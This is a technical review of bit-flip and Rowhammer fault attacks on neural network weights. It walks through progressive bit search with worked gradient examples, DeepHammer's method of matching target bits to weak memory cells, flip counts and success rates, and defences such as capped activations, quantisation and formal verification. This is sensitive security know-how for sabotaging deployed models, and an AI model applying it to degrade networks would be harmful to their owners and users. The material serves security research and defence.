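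Among the ImageNet networks, InceptionV3 had the lowest share of vulnerable parameters because it has extra output branches, called auxiliary classifiers, that are used only during training. When Hong and colleagues left these out of the count, the share rose from 40.8% to 46.5%. They also found that damage to the stored averages and variances in batch normalisation layers had a negligible effect. A damaged variance does little harm because the layer divides by its square root, so a huge value only shrinks the channel to almost nothing.

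### Networks built on a public model

Many developers build a network (the student) by taking a public one (the teacher), keeping its early layers unchanged, and training the rest for their own task. An attacker may know nothing about the student but can download the teacher and study it.

Hong and colleagues built two such students, one from VGG16 to recognise traffic signs and one from ResNet50 to recognise flowers. Both students kept their teacher's first ten layers unchanged. The researchers then flipped bits in 1,000 parameters from each layer and compared the effects on teacher and student. Every vulnerable parameter in the unchanged layers was vulnerable in both networks, and so were more than half of those in the retrained layers.

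This was to be expected in the unchanged layers, because their weights are identical and a value of 10^37 overwhelms whatever comes after it. In the retrained layers, training probably moved most weights only slightly, so positive weights below 1 stayed in that range. Keeping the finished network secret therefore offers little protection against untargeted damage if the teacher is public. The experiment compared weights but did not test whether an attacker could reach the student's copy in memory.

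### Misclassifying a single image

An attacker may prefer to change how a network classifies one image without changing its other answers. Hong and colleagues tested this on Base, LeNet5 and the CIFAR-10 version of AlexNet. They picked one image from each class. For each of the other classes, they counted the single-bit flips that made the network assign the image to that class while keeping the RAD below 0.05.

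Such flips were less common than those that damaged the whole network, but still numerous. In Base, a flip in any of 141 parameters could make the network label the chosen 4 a 6, and a flip in any of 209 could make it label the chosen 6 a 0. In AlexNet, about 8,000 of 2.5 million parameters could be used to make the network label the chosen frog a cat, but only about 3,000 to make it label the cat a frog, so the count also depended on the direction of the error.

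These counts come from one image per class, so different images might have given different counts. The limit on collateral damage is also loose. With ten equally common classes, the network could get about half of one class wrong and stay within an RAD of 0.05, so a flip meant to mislabel one frog image could also mislabel many others.

### Simulated Rowhammer attacks

In the experiments described so far, Hong and colleagues could flip any bit they chose. To judge what an attacker could do with real memory, they ran simulations based on a public database of Rowhammer flips in 12 memory setups. They had first built the attack on a physical machine but decided that results from their own memory chips would be hard to generalise. The simulations let them compare many setups, but they had to assume that the remaining steps of an attack would work as they had in earlier studies.

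In the surgical attack, the attacker knows the network and needs a memory cell that flips from 0 to 1 at the same position within a page as a harmful bit. Depending on the setup, the attacker had to try between 4 and 4,679 rows of memory before finding one, with a median of 64. At the 200 milliseconds per row that Hong and colleagues assumed, the search would take from less than a second to about 16 minutes. These times don't include getting the victim's weights into that cell's page, for which they relied on published methods.

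The number of rows was the same for all five ImageNet networks because each had so many vulnerable weights that they occupied all 1,024 positions for a 32-bit weight in a page. The number therefore depended on the memory rather than the network. This would not be true if only a few particular bits were harmful.

A blind attacker who flips one random bit in VGG16's weights has about a 1.32% chance (42.1% / 32) of causing an RAD above 0.1. The attacker can keep trying, and if each flip were independent, 52 flips would give roughly an even chance of success.

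Hong and colleagues simulated this attack against a program that repeatedly ran VGG16 on ImageNet photographs. They made 25 runs for each of the 12 memory setups, with up to 300 hammering attempts per run. On average, 15.6 of the 25 runs for each setup succeeded. The program crashed in only 6 of the 300 runs, presumably because the weights take up most of its memory and leave few places where a flip could cause a crash.

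Results varied widely between memory setups. Setup A_2, with 21,538 possible flips from 0 to 1, gave 24 successes out of 25. C_1, with 1,365, gave only one, but that flip produced an RAD of 0.9992. The caption of the figure with these results describes I_1 as the least vulnerable setup and C_1 as moderately vulnerable, whereas in Hong and colleagues' table C_1 has the fewest 0-to-1 flips of all 12 setups and I_1, with 4,781, is in the middle.

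Later summaries make the attack look easier and stealthier than the paper does. In a 2020 post, Hong writes that 62% of 7,500 bit-flip attempts succeeded and gives a crash rate of 0.08%. But the 62% is a share of runs (15.6 out of 25), each of which could contain hundreds of attempts, and the crash rate per run was 2% (6 out of 300). The simulation also confined all flips to the victim's program. Hong and colleagues argue that an attacker can influence where programs sit in memory well enough to justify this, but an attacker who fails to do so might also crash other programs or the operating system, which would attract attention. Also in 2020, Yao, Rakin and Fan described in *DeepHammer* an attack carried out on a real computer rather than in simulation.

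### Two remedies

Since the damage comes from enormous values, Hong and colleagues tried limiting values in two places. One was the output of each neuron, which they capped using ReLU6, a version of ReLU that replaces any value above 6 with 6. In a Base digit reader trained with ReLU6 from the start, only 1.4% of parameters were vulnerable, compared with 50.2% in the original, and accuracy was almost unchanged.

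A developer can also replace ReLU with ReLU6 in a trained network without retraining it, but a large network may rely on values above 6. Hong and colleagues therefore also tried ReLUA, which caps each layer at the largest value that the intact network produced there on the test images.

| Network | Activation | Top-1 accuracy | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ReLU | 56.52% | 47.34% |
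| | ReLU6 | 39.80% | 2.8% |
| | ReLUA | 56.52% | 5.32% |
| VGG16 | ReLU | 64.28% | 41.13% |
| | ReLU6 | 38.58% | 11.67% |
| | ReLUA | 64.28% | 12.14% |

ReLU6 lowered AlexNet's accuracy by almost 17 percentage points and VGG16's by almost 26, which few users would accept. ReLUA kept the accuracy and most of the protection. But it still left 12.14% of VGG16's parameters vulnerable, or about 17 million weights, and an attacker can succeed by flipping a bit in any one of them.

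Hong and colleagues point out that capping the activations can't protect the last layer, because its scores directly determine the classification. This may explain most of the vulnerability that remained in AlexNet. Its last layer, with 4,096 inputs and 1,000 outputs, holds 6.7% of the network's parameters, so if only the positive half are vulnerable, they make up about 3.4% of the total. VGG16's last layer is the same size but holds only 3% of that network's parameters, so most of its remaining vulnerable weights must be elsewhere. A capped neuron can still output its maximum for every image, and in VGG16 this was apparently enough to do harm. Researchers later took the idea of restricting the range of activations much further.

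The other approach changes how the network stores its weights. Hong and colleagues converted LeNet5 to 8-bit integers and again flipped every bit. The 32-bit network had 30,686 vulnerable parameters (49.0%), while the 8-bit network had none, because none of its roughly 500,000 possible flips caused an RAD above 0.1. The conversion reduced accuracy only from 99.24% to 99.03%. The 32-bit figures match the version with dropout and batch normalisation in their main results, not plain LeNet5, which had 46.8% vulnerable parameters.

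The study also tested a binarised LeNet5, in which most weights can only be −1 or 1. In this network, 1.0% of the parameters remained vulnerable, mostly in the first and last layers. The binarisation method leaves the first convolutional layer in floating point, and all 150 of its weights were vulnerable. In the last layer, half of the 840 weights were vulnerable, which is about what one would expect if that layer had also stayed in floating point. The vulnerable parameters were therefore probably the ones that had not been binarised.

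Quantising weights to 8 bits seemed to solve the problem because it left no exponent bits to flip. A single flip could then change a weight by at most about half the range of the layer's weights, and a network can usually tolerate one error of that size. The main drawback Hong and colleagues named was the time needed to retrain a large network from scratch. But TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, already had a tool for quantising networks after training, and many developers were quantising theirs anyway to save memory and time.

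However, Hong and colleagues had tested the 8-bit format on only one small digit classifier, and only with single flips. A network that survives any one flip may still fail after ten or twenty if an attacker chooses them for their combined effect. Rakin and colleagues searched for such combinations the same year, and most attacks that followed also targeted quantised networks. As late as 2025, *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* described it as unclear whether an attacker could plant a backdoor in a full-precision network after deployment.

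## 2019: progressive bit search in quantised networks

Rakin and colleagues presented their search for damaging combinations of bit flips at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2019. They first compared two versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. In the floating-point version, flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight made the network malfunction. They do not report how many weights they tried, but going by Hong and colleagues' counts for similar networks, such a flip should succeed about half the time. In the 8-bit version, 100 random flips lowered top-1 accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points.

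These random flips could hit any of the eight bits in a weight, so on average 12 or 13 of them hit a top bit. Yet Rakin and colleagues ruined the same 8-bit network with 13 flips that their algorithm chose. The attacker therefore has to pick the right weights as well as hit top bits.

ResNet-18 has 93,516,096 weight bits when stored at 8 bits per weight, which gives about 7 × 10^93 possible sets of 13 bits. No computer could try them all, so the progressive bit search (PBS) algorithm builds up a set one flip at a time.

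### The objective

The attacker runs a small sample of images, x, through the network. The target t for each image is the intact network's own prediction. If B stands for all the stored weight bits and B̂ for the same bits after the attack, the problem is to

maximise L(f(x; B̂), t) − L(f(x; B), t), subject to D(B̂, B) ≤ N_b

Here f is the network's output, L is the loss, D is the Hamming distance, and N_b is the maximum number of bits the attacker may change. The second term is the intact network's loss, which is constant, so the attacker is maximising the loss after the attack.

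The attacker wants low accuracy, but accuracy has no useful gradient to guide the search, because it stays constant under small changes in the weights and then jumps when the predicted class of an image changes. The loss changes smoothly, but it can keep growing as the network becomes more confident in answers that are already wrong, which does not lower accuracy further.

### The gradient of a single bit

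PBS ranks bits by how strongly the loss depends on them, whereas training software normally computes a gradient for each weight. The chain rule connects the two. An 8-bit weight w with scale Δ and bits b7 to b0 has the value

w = Δ × (−128 b7 + 64 b6 + 32 b5 + … + 2 b1 + b0)

If the bits are treated for a moment as ordinary numbers that can vary a little, then

∂L/∂b_i = 2^i × Δ × ∂L/∂w, for i from 0 to 6

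∂L/∂b7 = −128 × Δ × ∂L/∂w

One backward pass gives ∂L/∂w for every weight, and multiplying this by a bit's place value gives that bit's gradient.

Within a weight, the top bit has the largest absolute gradient, twice that of the next bit. The second bit of one weight can outrank the top bit of another in the same layer only if the first weight's absolute gradient is more than twice the other's. The ranking therefore favours the top bits of the weights to which the loss is most sensitive.

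A stored bit cannot vary a little, of course. It can only go from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Extending the slope over that whole step gives a prediction for the flip:

predicted change in loss = (1 − 2b_i) × ∂L/∂b_i

The factor 1 − 2b_i is +1 if the bit is 0 and −1 if the bit is 1.

### Which flips the search permits

Rakin and colleagues adapted their rule for flipping bits from the fast gradient sign method, an earlier attack that alters images instead of weights. That method moves each pixel a small step in whichever direction raises the loss. Doing the same with bits could turn a 1 into a 2 or a 0 into a −1, which memory cannot store. They therefore permit a flip only if it moves the bit in the direction of its gradient:

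| Stored bit | Gradient of the loss | Flip permitted | Bit afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | positive | yes | 1 |
| 0 | negative | no | 0 |
| 1 | positive | no | 1 |
| 1 | negative | yes | 0 |

The two permitted cases are exactly those in which the loss is predicted to increase. A permitted flip of a top bit reverses the sign of the weight, because it subtracts 128 from an integer between 0 and 127 or adds 128 to a negative one, so a weight near zero becomes one of the largest in its layer in magnitude.

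### One round of the search

In each round, the attacker first computes gradients from the sample images. The in-layer search then goes through the layers one at a time. In each layer, it flips the bit whose gradient has the largest absolute value, measures the loss on the sample, and restores the bit. The cross-layer search then compares the losses from all the layers and permanently flips the bit that produced the highest one. The next round computes new gradients from the damaged network. The search stops when accuracy is low enough or after a set number of rounds.

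PBS measures the loss because the gradient does not predict it reliably. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the weight's current value, but flipping the top bit changes the weight by about the magnitude of the largest weight in the layer. Over that distance, the loss may rise much more or much less than the slope predicts. The gradient is accurate enough to shortlist bits, and PBS then chooses among them by measured loss.

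The search flips one bit per round by default, but it can flip several. *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (2024) varied the number of flips per round in a different attack, on floating-point networks, and found that, for the same total number of flips, more rounds with fewer flips in each did more damage. A likely reason is that the attacker can then choose later flips based on the damage already done.

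The ranking ignores the gradient's sign, so the top-ranked bit may be one that the truth table does not allow to be flipped. Taken literally, the equations of Rakin and colleagues then leave that layer unchanged, so its measured loss equals the current loss, and the search selects it only if every other candidate would lower the loss. If that happens, the round changes nothing, and neither would the next round with the same images. Later descriptions avoid this problem. *T-BFA* (2020), which adapts the search to targeted attacks, adds flip direction as a second criterion for choosing a layer's candidate. In *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023), Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues describe a search that considers several top-ranked candidates and, if no single flip raises the loss, tries two or more together.

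### A worked step

Suppose layer A has a scale of 0.01, and its steepest gradient, −2, belongs to a weight stored as the integer 5, or 00000101. The negative gradient means that lowering this weight would raise the loss. The eight bits have these gradients:

| Bit | Place value | Stored bit | Gradient | Flip permitted | Integer after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b7 | −128 | 0 | +2.56 | yes | −123 |
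| b6 | 64 | 0 | −1.28 | no | |
| b5 | 32 | 0 | −0.64 | no | |
| b4 | 16 | 0 | −0.32 | no | |
| b3 | 8 | 0 | −0.16 | no | |
| b2 | 4 | 1 | −0.08 | yes | 1 |
| b1 | 2 | 0 | −0.04 | no | |
| b0 | 1 | 1 | −0.02 | yes | 4 |

The top bit has the largest gradient and can be flipped. Flipping it would change the weight from 0.05 to −1.23, a change of −1.28. Multiplying this change by the weight's gradient of −2 gives a predicted rise in the loss of 2.56.

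Layer B has a scale of 0.02. Its candidate weight is stored as −3, or 11111101, and has a gradient of +1, so raising it would raise the loss. The gradient of its top bit is −128 × 0.02 × 1 = −2.56. Because the stored bit is 1 and its gradient is negative, the attack can flip it to 0. The integer becomes 125 and the weight moves from −0.06 to 2.50. The predicted rise in loss is again 2.56.

The gradients give the same estimated rise in loss, 2.56, for both flips, so PBS chooses between them by measuring the loss after each one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the loss on the sample is 0.60 before the round, 0.95 with only the flip in A, and 1.80 with only the flip in B. PBS restores the weight in A to 5, makes the flip in B permanent, and computes new gradients for the next round. Both measured rises are well below 2.56, as can easily happen when a gradient is used to estimate the effect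 of such a large change in a weight.

If the weight in layer A had a gradient of +2 instead, its top bit would still rank first, with a gradient of −2.56, but the attack could not flip it because subtracting 128 would lower the loss. A search that skips such bits would next consider b6, which would have a gradient of +1.28. Flipping b6 would change the weight from 5 to 69.

### Cost and a logged attack

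Rakin and colleagues give the computational complexity of a round as O(L × N), where L is the number of layers and N is the number of top-ranked bits that the search checks. The search never has to test every bit in the network.

elliothe published a version of the researchers' program on GitHub as *BFA*, with logs from May 2020. In the logs for the 8-bit ResNet-18, the first two flips took 1.8 and 1.3 seconds to find using a sample of 128 images. ResNet-18 has 21 layers of the relevant kinds, including three small ones on its shortcut connections. If most of that time went into measuring the loss once per layer, testing each of the 93.5 million bits at the same speed would take two to three months per flip.

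| Flip | Layer | Weight before and after | Loss on the sample | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.6131 | 69.50% |
| First | First convolution | 21 to −107 | 0.8230 | 67.54% |
| Second | A shortcut convolution | −1 to 127 | 1.4941 | 59.75% |

Each flip changed the top bit of a fairly small weight and reversed its sign. The first did more damage than 100 random flips, and the second did nearly four times as much damage as the first.

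elliothe also attacked an 8-bit MobileNet-V2, a compact ImageNet classifier designed for phones. A single flip, found with a sample of only ten images, changed a weight from −41 to 87 and cut accuracy from 71.1% to 0.2%. The weight belongs to a layer in which each filter reads just one channel and has nine weights, so there are few other products to offset a wrong one. This may be part of the reason why one flip was enough. In any case, Hong and colleagues' finding that an 8-bit LeNet5 survives any single flip does not hold for 8-bit networks in general.

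### Flips needed on ImageNet

Rakin and colleagues quantised four public ImageNet classifiers to 8 bits without retraining them. They attacked each network five times, each time with a different random sample of images, and counted the bit flips needed to push top-1 accuracy below 0.2%, which is close to chance.

| Network | Weight bits | Accuracy at 8 bits | Median flips | Share of bits flipped |
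|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 488,806,720 | 56.13% | 17 | 0.0000035% |
| ResNet-18 | 93,516,096 | 69.50% | 13 | 0.0000139% |
| ResNet-34 | 174,381,376 | 73.13% | 11 | 0.0000063% |
| ResNet-50 | 204,456,256 | 75.84% | 11 | 0.0000054% |

The shares in the last column follow from the other figures. For ResNet-50, the paper instead reports a share of 0.000003% and 50 million weights, but dividing the bit count by eight gives 25.6 million weights. The wrong percentage probably comes from the wrong number of weights, since eleven flips among 50 million 8-bit weights would be 0.00000275% of the bits. The correct share is about twice as large but still only one bit in 18.6 million.

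Accuracy never fell to 0%. An attacker who alters images can tailor a change to each one, but a bit-flip attacker has to mislead the network on every image with the same damaged weights. Rakin and colleagues therefore consider an attack completely successful when it reduces accuracy to the level of random guessing.

They also varied the sample size on ResNet-18 from 16 to 256 images. Samples of 128 worked best, followed by 32, 256, 64 and 16. The differences between the larger samples were probably mostly noise, since they showed no steady trend and each size had only five trials. Even 16 images were enough for an effective attack, so an attacker needs very little data.

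### Flips needed on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Rakin and colleagues retrained networks of 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers at three precisions. They list the number of flips for each of five trials that pushed accuracy below 11%:

| Network | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 7, 10, 10, 12, 17 | 8, 8, 11, 12, 13 | 7, 7, 7, 8, 12 |
| ResNet-32 | 8, 9, 12, 13, 31 | 9, 10, 12, 14, 23 | 10, 12, 14, 14, 17 |
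| ResNet-44 | 6, 10, 11, 13, 22 | 13, 13, 15, 16, 17 | 14, 14, 15, 16, 50 |
| ResNet-56 | 16, 17, 18, 22, 22 | 16, 16, 17, 20, 21 | 9, 21, 21, 23, 24 |

In 48 of the 60 trials, the attack took fewer than 20 flips. The trials for each network and precision used different samples of images, and this alone could greatly change the number of flips needed. For the 4-bit ResNet-44, the attack succeeded within 16 flips with four of the samples but took 50 with the fifth.

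Precision made no clear difference. Quantisation helps to explain this, because flipping a weight's top bit moves it by slightly more than the largest weight in the layer at any precision. With N bits, the largest weight is 2^(N−1) − 1 steps from zero and the top bit is worth 2^(N−1) steps, so the ratio is 128/127 for 8 bits, 32/31 for 6 bits and 8/7 for 4 bits.

Rakin and colleagues concluded from their ImageNet figures that larger ResNets need fewer flips. In their CIFAR-10 results, however, the median number of flips for 8-bit weights rose from 10 in the 20-layer network to 18 in the 56-layer one. The drop from 13 to 11 on ImageNet is weak evidence for any rule about size, given how much individual trials varied.

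### Early and late layers

PBS can choose bits anywhere in the network but often concentrates on the early layers. In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, 9 of the 15 flips that reduced accuracy to 10% were in the first six layers. Rakin and colleagues then restricted the attack to one layer at a time. Twenty flips in the first convolutional layer cut accuracy to 10.06%, whereas 20 in the last layer left it at 84.61%.

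They attribute this to errors near the input growing as later layers multiply them. The type of layer probably contributes too, since a wrong convolutional weight affects a whole channel, while a wrong weight in the last layer affects only one class's score.

Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much each layer's flips contributed to the loss of accuracy. In VGG-11, a shallower relative of VGG16, the first convolutional layer received 22% of the flips but accounted for 51% of the damage. In ResNet-20, the flips were spread more evenly, as Rakin and colleagues had observed in ResNets compared with VGG16, but flips near the input still caused most of the damage. The first seven layers received half of the flips and accounted for 73% of the damage, while the last six convolutional layers received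 22% and accounted for less than 6%.

### An attempt at adversarial training

The usual way to protect a network against altered images is to include them in its training. Rakin and colleagues tried the equivalent for bit flips. For each batch of training images, they used PBS to flip one bit and trained the network to keep the loss low both with and without that flip. This did not make the network more robust, though they report no figures. They attribute the failure to the size of the search space. Training can make a network tolerate some flips, but with 93 million bits an attacker will always find others. Training on one flip at a time may also prepare the network poorly for an attack that combines a dozen.

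### How much the flip count varies

The tables above treat the number of flips as a property of a network design. Hector and colleagues tested how stable that number is. They trained 8-bit versions of ResNet-20 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 five times each, from different random starting weights, and attacked every copy with five different samples of 256 images. For each copy they averaged the number of flips needed to reach four levels of accuracy. The averages covered these ranges:

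| Accuracy to reach | ResNet-20, five copies | VGG-11, five copies |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6 to 3.6 flips | 3.0 to 4.0 flips |
| 50% | 2.4 to 6.6 | 6.6 to 9.0 |
| 25% | 3.6 to 12.4 | 13.2 to 19.6 |
| 11% | 7.0 to 27.4 | 42.6 to 113.2 |

When the goal was the usual 11% accuracy, the most robust copy of ResNet-20 withstood about four times as many flips as the weakest. For one copy of VGG-11, the number of flips needed had a standard deviation of 52 across different choices of sample images. Attacking a single trained network with a single set of sample images is therefore weak evidence of how robust its design is.

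Most of this spread comes from the last part of the attack. On average, VGG-11 fell to 25% accuracy after about 15 flips but took about 73 to reach 11%, so nearly four-fifths of the flips removed only the last 14 points. This may be because PBS maximises loss rather than minimising accuracy. Once most answers are wrong, it can raise the loss further by making them more confidently wrong, without causing new errors. Hector and colleagues argue that a classifier with 25% accuracy is already useless and that papers should report several intermediate goals. Judged by such goals, PBS looks more consistent and more dangerous than the flip counts for reaching chance accuracy suggest.

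The strict goal caused a different problem in a 2026 comparison by Abumandour and colleagues. PBS brought four quantised networks to chance accuracy in 6 to 19 flips. On two others, it stopped too early because it checked accuracy only on its own sample. On the evaluation images, ResNet50 fell from 96.1% to 13.0%, where chance was 11.2%, and MobileNetV1 ended at 50.3%, where chance was 50%. Both runs count as failures under the strict goal, although they left the networks practically useless.

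He, Rakin and colleagues, who invented PBS, also reported inconsistent results. In their 2020 paper, *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, they tested possible defences on VGG-11 and other networks. Hector and colleagues noticed that the paper gives two averages for attacks on the same undefended VGG-11, 56.6 flips in one experiment and 16.4 in another. They reran the original code and got results close to 56.

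When other researchers asked about this, He and colleagues supplied a trained VGG-11 that fails after only 10 flips. Hector and colleagues found that nearly all its weights were close to zero, but each layer had one with a magnitude of about 3. That weight sets the scale for the whole layer, so flipping the top bit of any other weight moves it by about 3. None of the five copies they trained had such outliers. A defence tested on the supplied network could look effective merely by preventing outliers.

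### Dependence on architecture and training

Early tests of PBS covered only convolutional networks. Hector and colleagues also attacked a fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits, with four layers of 512, 256, 128 and 10 neurons. Unlike VGG-11 and ResNet-20, this network had its steepest gradients in the later layers, so PBS selected bits in those layers.

How the network was trained also affected the attack. The learning rate sets the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights. When Hector and colleagues started training at a rate of 0.01, every flip landed in the last layer. At 0.1, 56% landed in the second layer, 20% in the third and 24% in the last. The number of flips needed to reach chance accuracy differed by about 45 between the two versions. For VGG-11, the lower rate added almost 20 flips to an attack that aimed for 20% accuracy, while for ResNet-20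 the rate made no difference. The method for setting the random starting weights had little effect on either convolutional network and changed the count for the fully connected one by at most 10 flips.

These differences matter for claims about defences. If a defended network takes 20 more flips to ruin than an undefended one, but the two were trained with different settings, the settings alone could explain the gain.

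PBS hardly works on some networks. Kummer and colleagues applied it to quantised graph neural networks, which take in nodes and connections, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, instead of images. On tasks that require distinguishing graphs by their structure, one common design resisted PBS so well that in some cases the search barely outperformed random flips, even after more than 2,000 flips. The design was still vulnerable to other bit-flip attacks, since one they developed to make the network confuse graphs with different structures succeeded with far fewer flips.

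### Why a greedy search proves no minimum

PBS is a greedy algorithm, meaning it always takes the step that looks best at the moment. If it ruins a network in 11 flips, 11 are enough, but a better search might need fewer. PBS will miss any pair of flips that do great damage together if each looks unpromising alone.

Hector and colleagues demonstrated the weakness by adding a convolutional layer with 32 filters to the front of their fully connected digit reader. PBS still made almost all its flips in the last layer. When they restricted the search to the new first layer, it needed over 50 fewer flips to reduce accuracy to 20%. An optimal search would never do worse with more bits to choose from, so ordinary PBS was far from optimal here.

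This happens because the flips affect each other. At each step, a flip in the last layer raised the loss most, but several flips in the first layer would have reinforced one another as their effects passed through the network. Flips in a late layer also change the gradients of earlier layers, because the backward pass multiplies by the later weights. After ten flips in the last layer, the gradients in the first layer were much steeper, even though PBS had not yet flipped any bits there. Confining the search to the first layer does not always help, however. On the original network without the convolutional layer, it took about 40 more flips than PBS to reach 50% accuracy.

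The ranking rule is another weak point. Hector and colleagues cite Lee and Chandrakasan, who found that in networks with most connections pruned, ranking weights by the product of weight and gradient led to more efficient attacks than ranking by the gradient alone.

PBS also searches only the weights of convolutional and fully connected layers, which leaves out the biases. PBS took 6 to 19 flips to bring four networks to chance accuracy. Abumandour and colleagues did the same to those networks by flipping random bits in the 32-bit biases, with a median of 2 to 4 flips in successful runs.

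A network's resistance to PBS therefore does not prove that it is secure. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed BFAVerifier to seek such a proof for a quantised network and a defined range of inputs, such as a digit with slightly varied pixels. The tool replaces the weight or bias under attack with an interval covering its possible values after a flip, then calculates bounds on the network's outputs. If the bounds guarantee that the correct class still scores highest, the proof is complete for that parameter. If they are too loose to guarantee this, the tool formulates the question as a mixed-integer linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly, given enough time.

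With this second step, the method is sound and complete, meaning it never certifies a vulnerable network as safe and can in principle settle every case. It was up to 30 times faster than checking each possible flip separately. By default, however, the guarantee covers attacks on only one parameter, and it applies only to the chosen range of inputs, not to overall accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested fully connected networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, built to recognise digits or help aircraft avoid collisions. Ruling out every combination of 13 flips in ResNet-18 would be a far larger problem.

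### The missing limit on flips

Rakin and colleagues' objective limits the number of changed bits to N_b, but their experiments do not set this limit in advance. They run PBS until accuracy is near chance and then report how many flips it took. Hector and colleagues point out that most later studies did the same, in effect letting the attacker cause as many faults as the goal requires. They recommend fixing a limit, because real fault injection usually allows only a limited number of flips.

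Kummer and colleagues cite estimates that an attacker could achieve at most 24 to 50 precise flips within several hours. The median attacks on ImageNet networks stay within that limit. Most of the averages for bringing VGG-11 to 11% accuracy exceed it, but every copy fell to 25% in fewer than 20 flips on average. The limit would therefore change how the networks rank more than it would change the conclusion that PBS can make them useless.

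## From 2020: limiting the search to bits that real memory can flip

Progressive bit search identifies which bits to flip, but an attacker also needs a way to flip them. Rakin and colleagues simulated the flips by changing bits in a copy of the weights. This shows how the flips would affect the network, but not whether they can be produced in a real memory chip. A partial demonstration causes faults in real hardware but gives the attacker help, such as a signal from the victim's program that marks the right moment. In an end-to-end demonstration, the attacker's own program alters the weights of a running network, and the researchers then measure the network's accuracy.

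### The chance of finding a suitable cell

The operating system can load a page of weights into almost any free part of memory, but each bit keeps its position within the page. To flip a particular bit, the attacker therefore needs a weak cell at the same position in some usable page, and that cell must flip in the right direction. A page has 32,768 bit positions and each bit can flip in one of two directions, so there are 65,536 combinations.

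Suppose the attacker knows of n weak cells, spread evenly over these combinations, and that m of the combinations would serve the attack. The chance that at least one cell fits is

P = 1 − (1 − m / 65,536)^n

Yao and colleagues found about 600,000 weak cells in the memory they used for DeepHammer, their 2020 attack on quantised networks. For a 4-gigabyte module, that is 17.5 per million bits. To see how the attack would fare on sturdier memory, they also repeated the search with random samples of 10%, 1% and 0.1% of these cells. The formula gives the following chances:

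| Weak cells | Per million bits | One exact bit | All of 13 exact bits | Any one of 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 17.5 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | over 0.9999 |
| 60,000 | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.0013 | over 0.9999 |
| 6,000 | 0.175 | 0.087 | 2 × 10^−14 | over 0.9999 |
| 600 | 0.0175 | 0.009 | 3 × 10^−27 | 0.9999 |

(The column for 13 bits treats the matches as independent, and the last column assumes that the 1,000 bits need 1,000 different combinations.)

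On the original module, an attacker could nearly always flip a fixed list of 13 bits, the median number that Rakin and colleagues needed for ResNet-18. On a module with a tenth as many weak cells, the chance drops to about one in 770. But an attacker who can use any one of 1,000 bits can expect to find one that will flip, even on the memory with the fewest weak cells. Attackers have this choice with large floating-point networks because so many of the top exponent bits do harm when flipped.

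A quantised network usually needs several flips, but the attacker still has many bits to choose from. Yao and colleagues tested this in a simulation on VGG16 that ignored the limits on which bits real memory can flip. They repeated the search over ten rounds, each time excluding the bits already found, and the new sets of bits did about as much damage as the first.

### How DeepHammer skips impossible bits

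Before the attack, the attacker tests memory that belongs to their own program and records the position and flip direction of each weak cell. This step doesn't involve the victim's network. It took Yao and colleagues about five hours for each of the module's 16 banks, the blocks into which a memory chip divides its rows.

The search then builds a chain of flips in rounds. As in progressive bit search, each round uses gradients to shortlist bits in every layer and tests them one at a time in a copy of the network. DeepHammer ranks all the tested bits by the damage they did. Starting with the most damaging, it checks each bit against the record of weak cells for a matching position and direction. The first bit with a match joins the chain and stays flipped in the copy for the next round.

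The search can use each physical location only once and flip only one bit per page of weights. It prioritizes bits that have many matching cells in memory.

In the chain that Yao and colleagues list for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the first entry is position 4,847 in one page of weights, where the attacker has to change a 1 to a 0. If no usable page had a weak cell at position 4,847 that could flip from 1 to 0, the search would have moved on to another bit. Twelve of the 13 positions in this chain are the eighth bit of a byte. If the count within each byte starts from the lowest bit, these are the top bits of 8-bit weights, so the restricted search still found mostly top bits.

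The preference for bits with many matches matters because an attacker cannot take over all of the memory. Yao and colleagues needed to allocate about 12% of it to place all the pages in a chain, and 20% was almost always enough. On a single 4-gigabyte module, 12% would contain about 72,000 weak cells. The formula then gives a 0.67 chance of finding a match for one exact bit, but only about a 0.005 chance of finding matches for 13 exact bits.

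On the real machine, more than 60% of the vulnerable pages had at least two weak cells. Unplanned flips made the attack less damaging, which surprised the researchers, so the attacker has to flip the chosen bit without disturbing the other weak cells in the page.

The second complication was that some cells flipped in the opposite direction after a restart. The memory controller, which passes data between processor and memory, scrambles the data using a random value chosen at start-up. A weak cell still loses its charge in only one way, but after a restart the same charge may represent the opposite bit value. The cell's position does not change, so the attacker only has to recheck the flip directions of the cells they plan to use, which takes minutes rather than hours.

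### Flips, time and hardware

Yao and colleagues searched for chains in 12 networks with 8-bit weights. The table gives the shortest chain they found for each network and the accuracy if every bit in it flips:

| Task | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | LeNet | 90.20% | 10.00% | 3 |
| Spoken commands | VGG-11 | 96.36% | 3.43% | 5 |
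| | VGG-13 | 96.38% | 3.25% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 90.70% | 10.92% | 21 |
| | AlexNet | 84.40% | 10.46% | 5 |
| | VGG-11 | 89.40% | 10.27% | 3 |
| | VGG16 | 93.24% | 10.82% | 13 |
| ImageNet | SqueezeNet | 57.00% | 0.16% | 18 |
| | MobileNet-V2 | 72.01% | 0.19% | 2 |
| | ResNet-18 | 69.52% | 0.19% | 24 |
| | ResNet-34 | 72.78% | 0.18% | 23 |
| | ResNet-50 | 75.56% | 0.17% | 23 |

The last three networks needed about twice as many flips as in the simulations by Rakin and colleagues. The limits of the memory may not explain all of the difference. When Yao and colleagues ran the search on ResNet-20 without those limits, it still needed 20 flips, compared with 21 with them.

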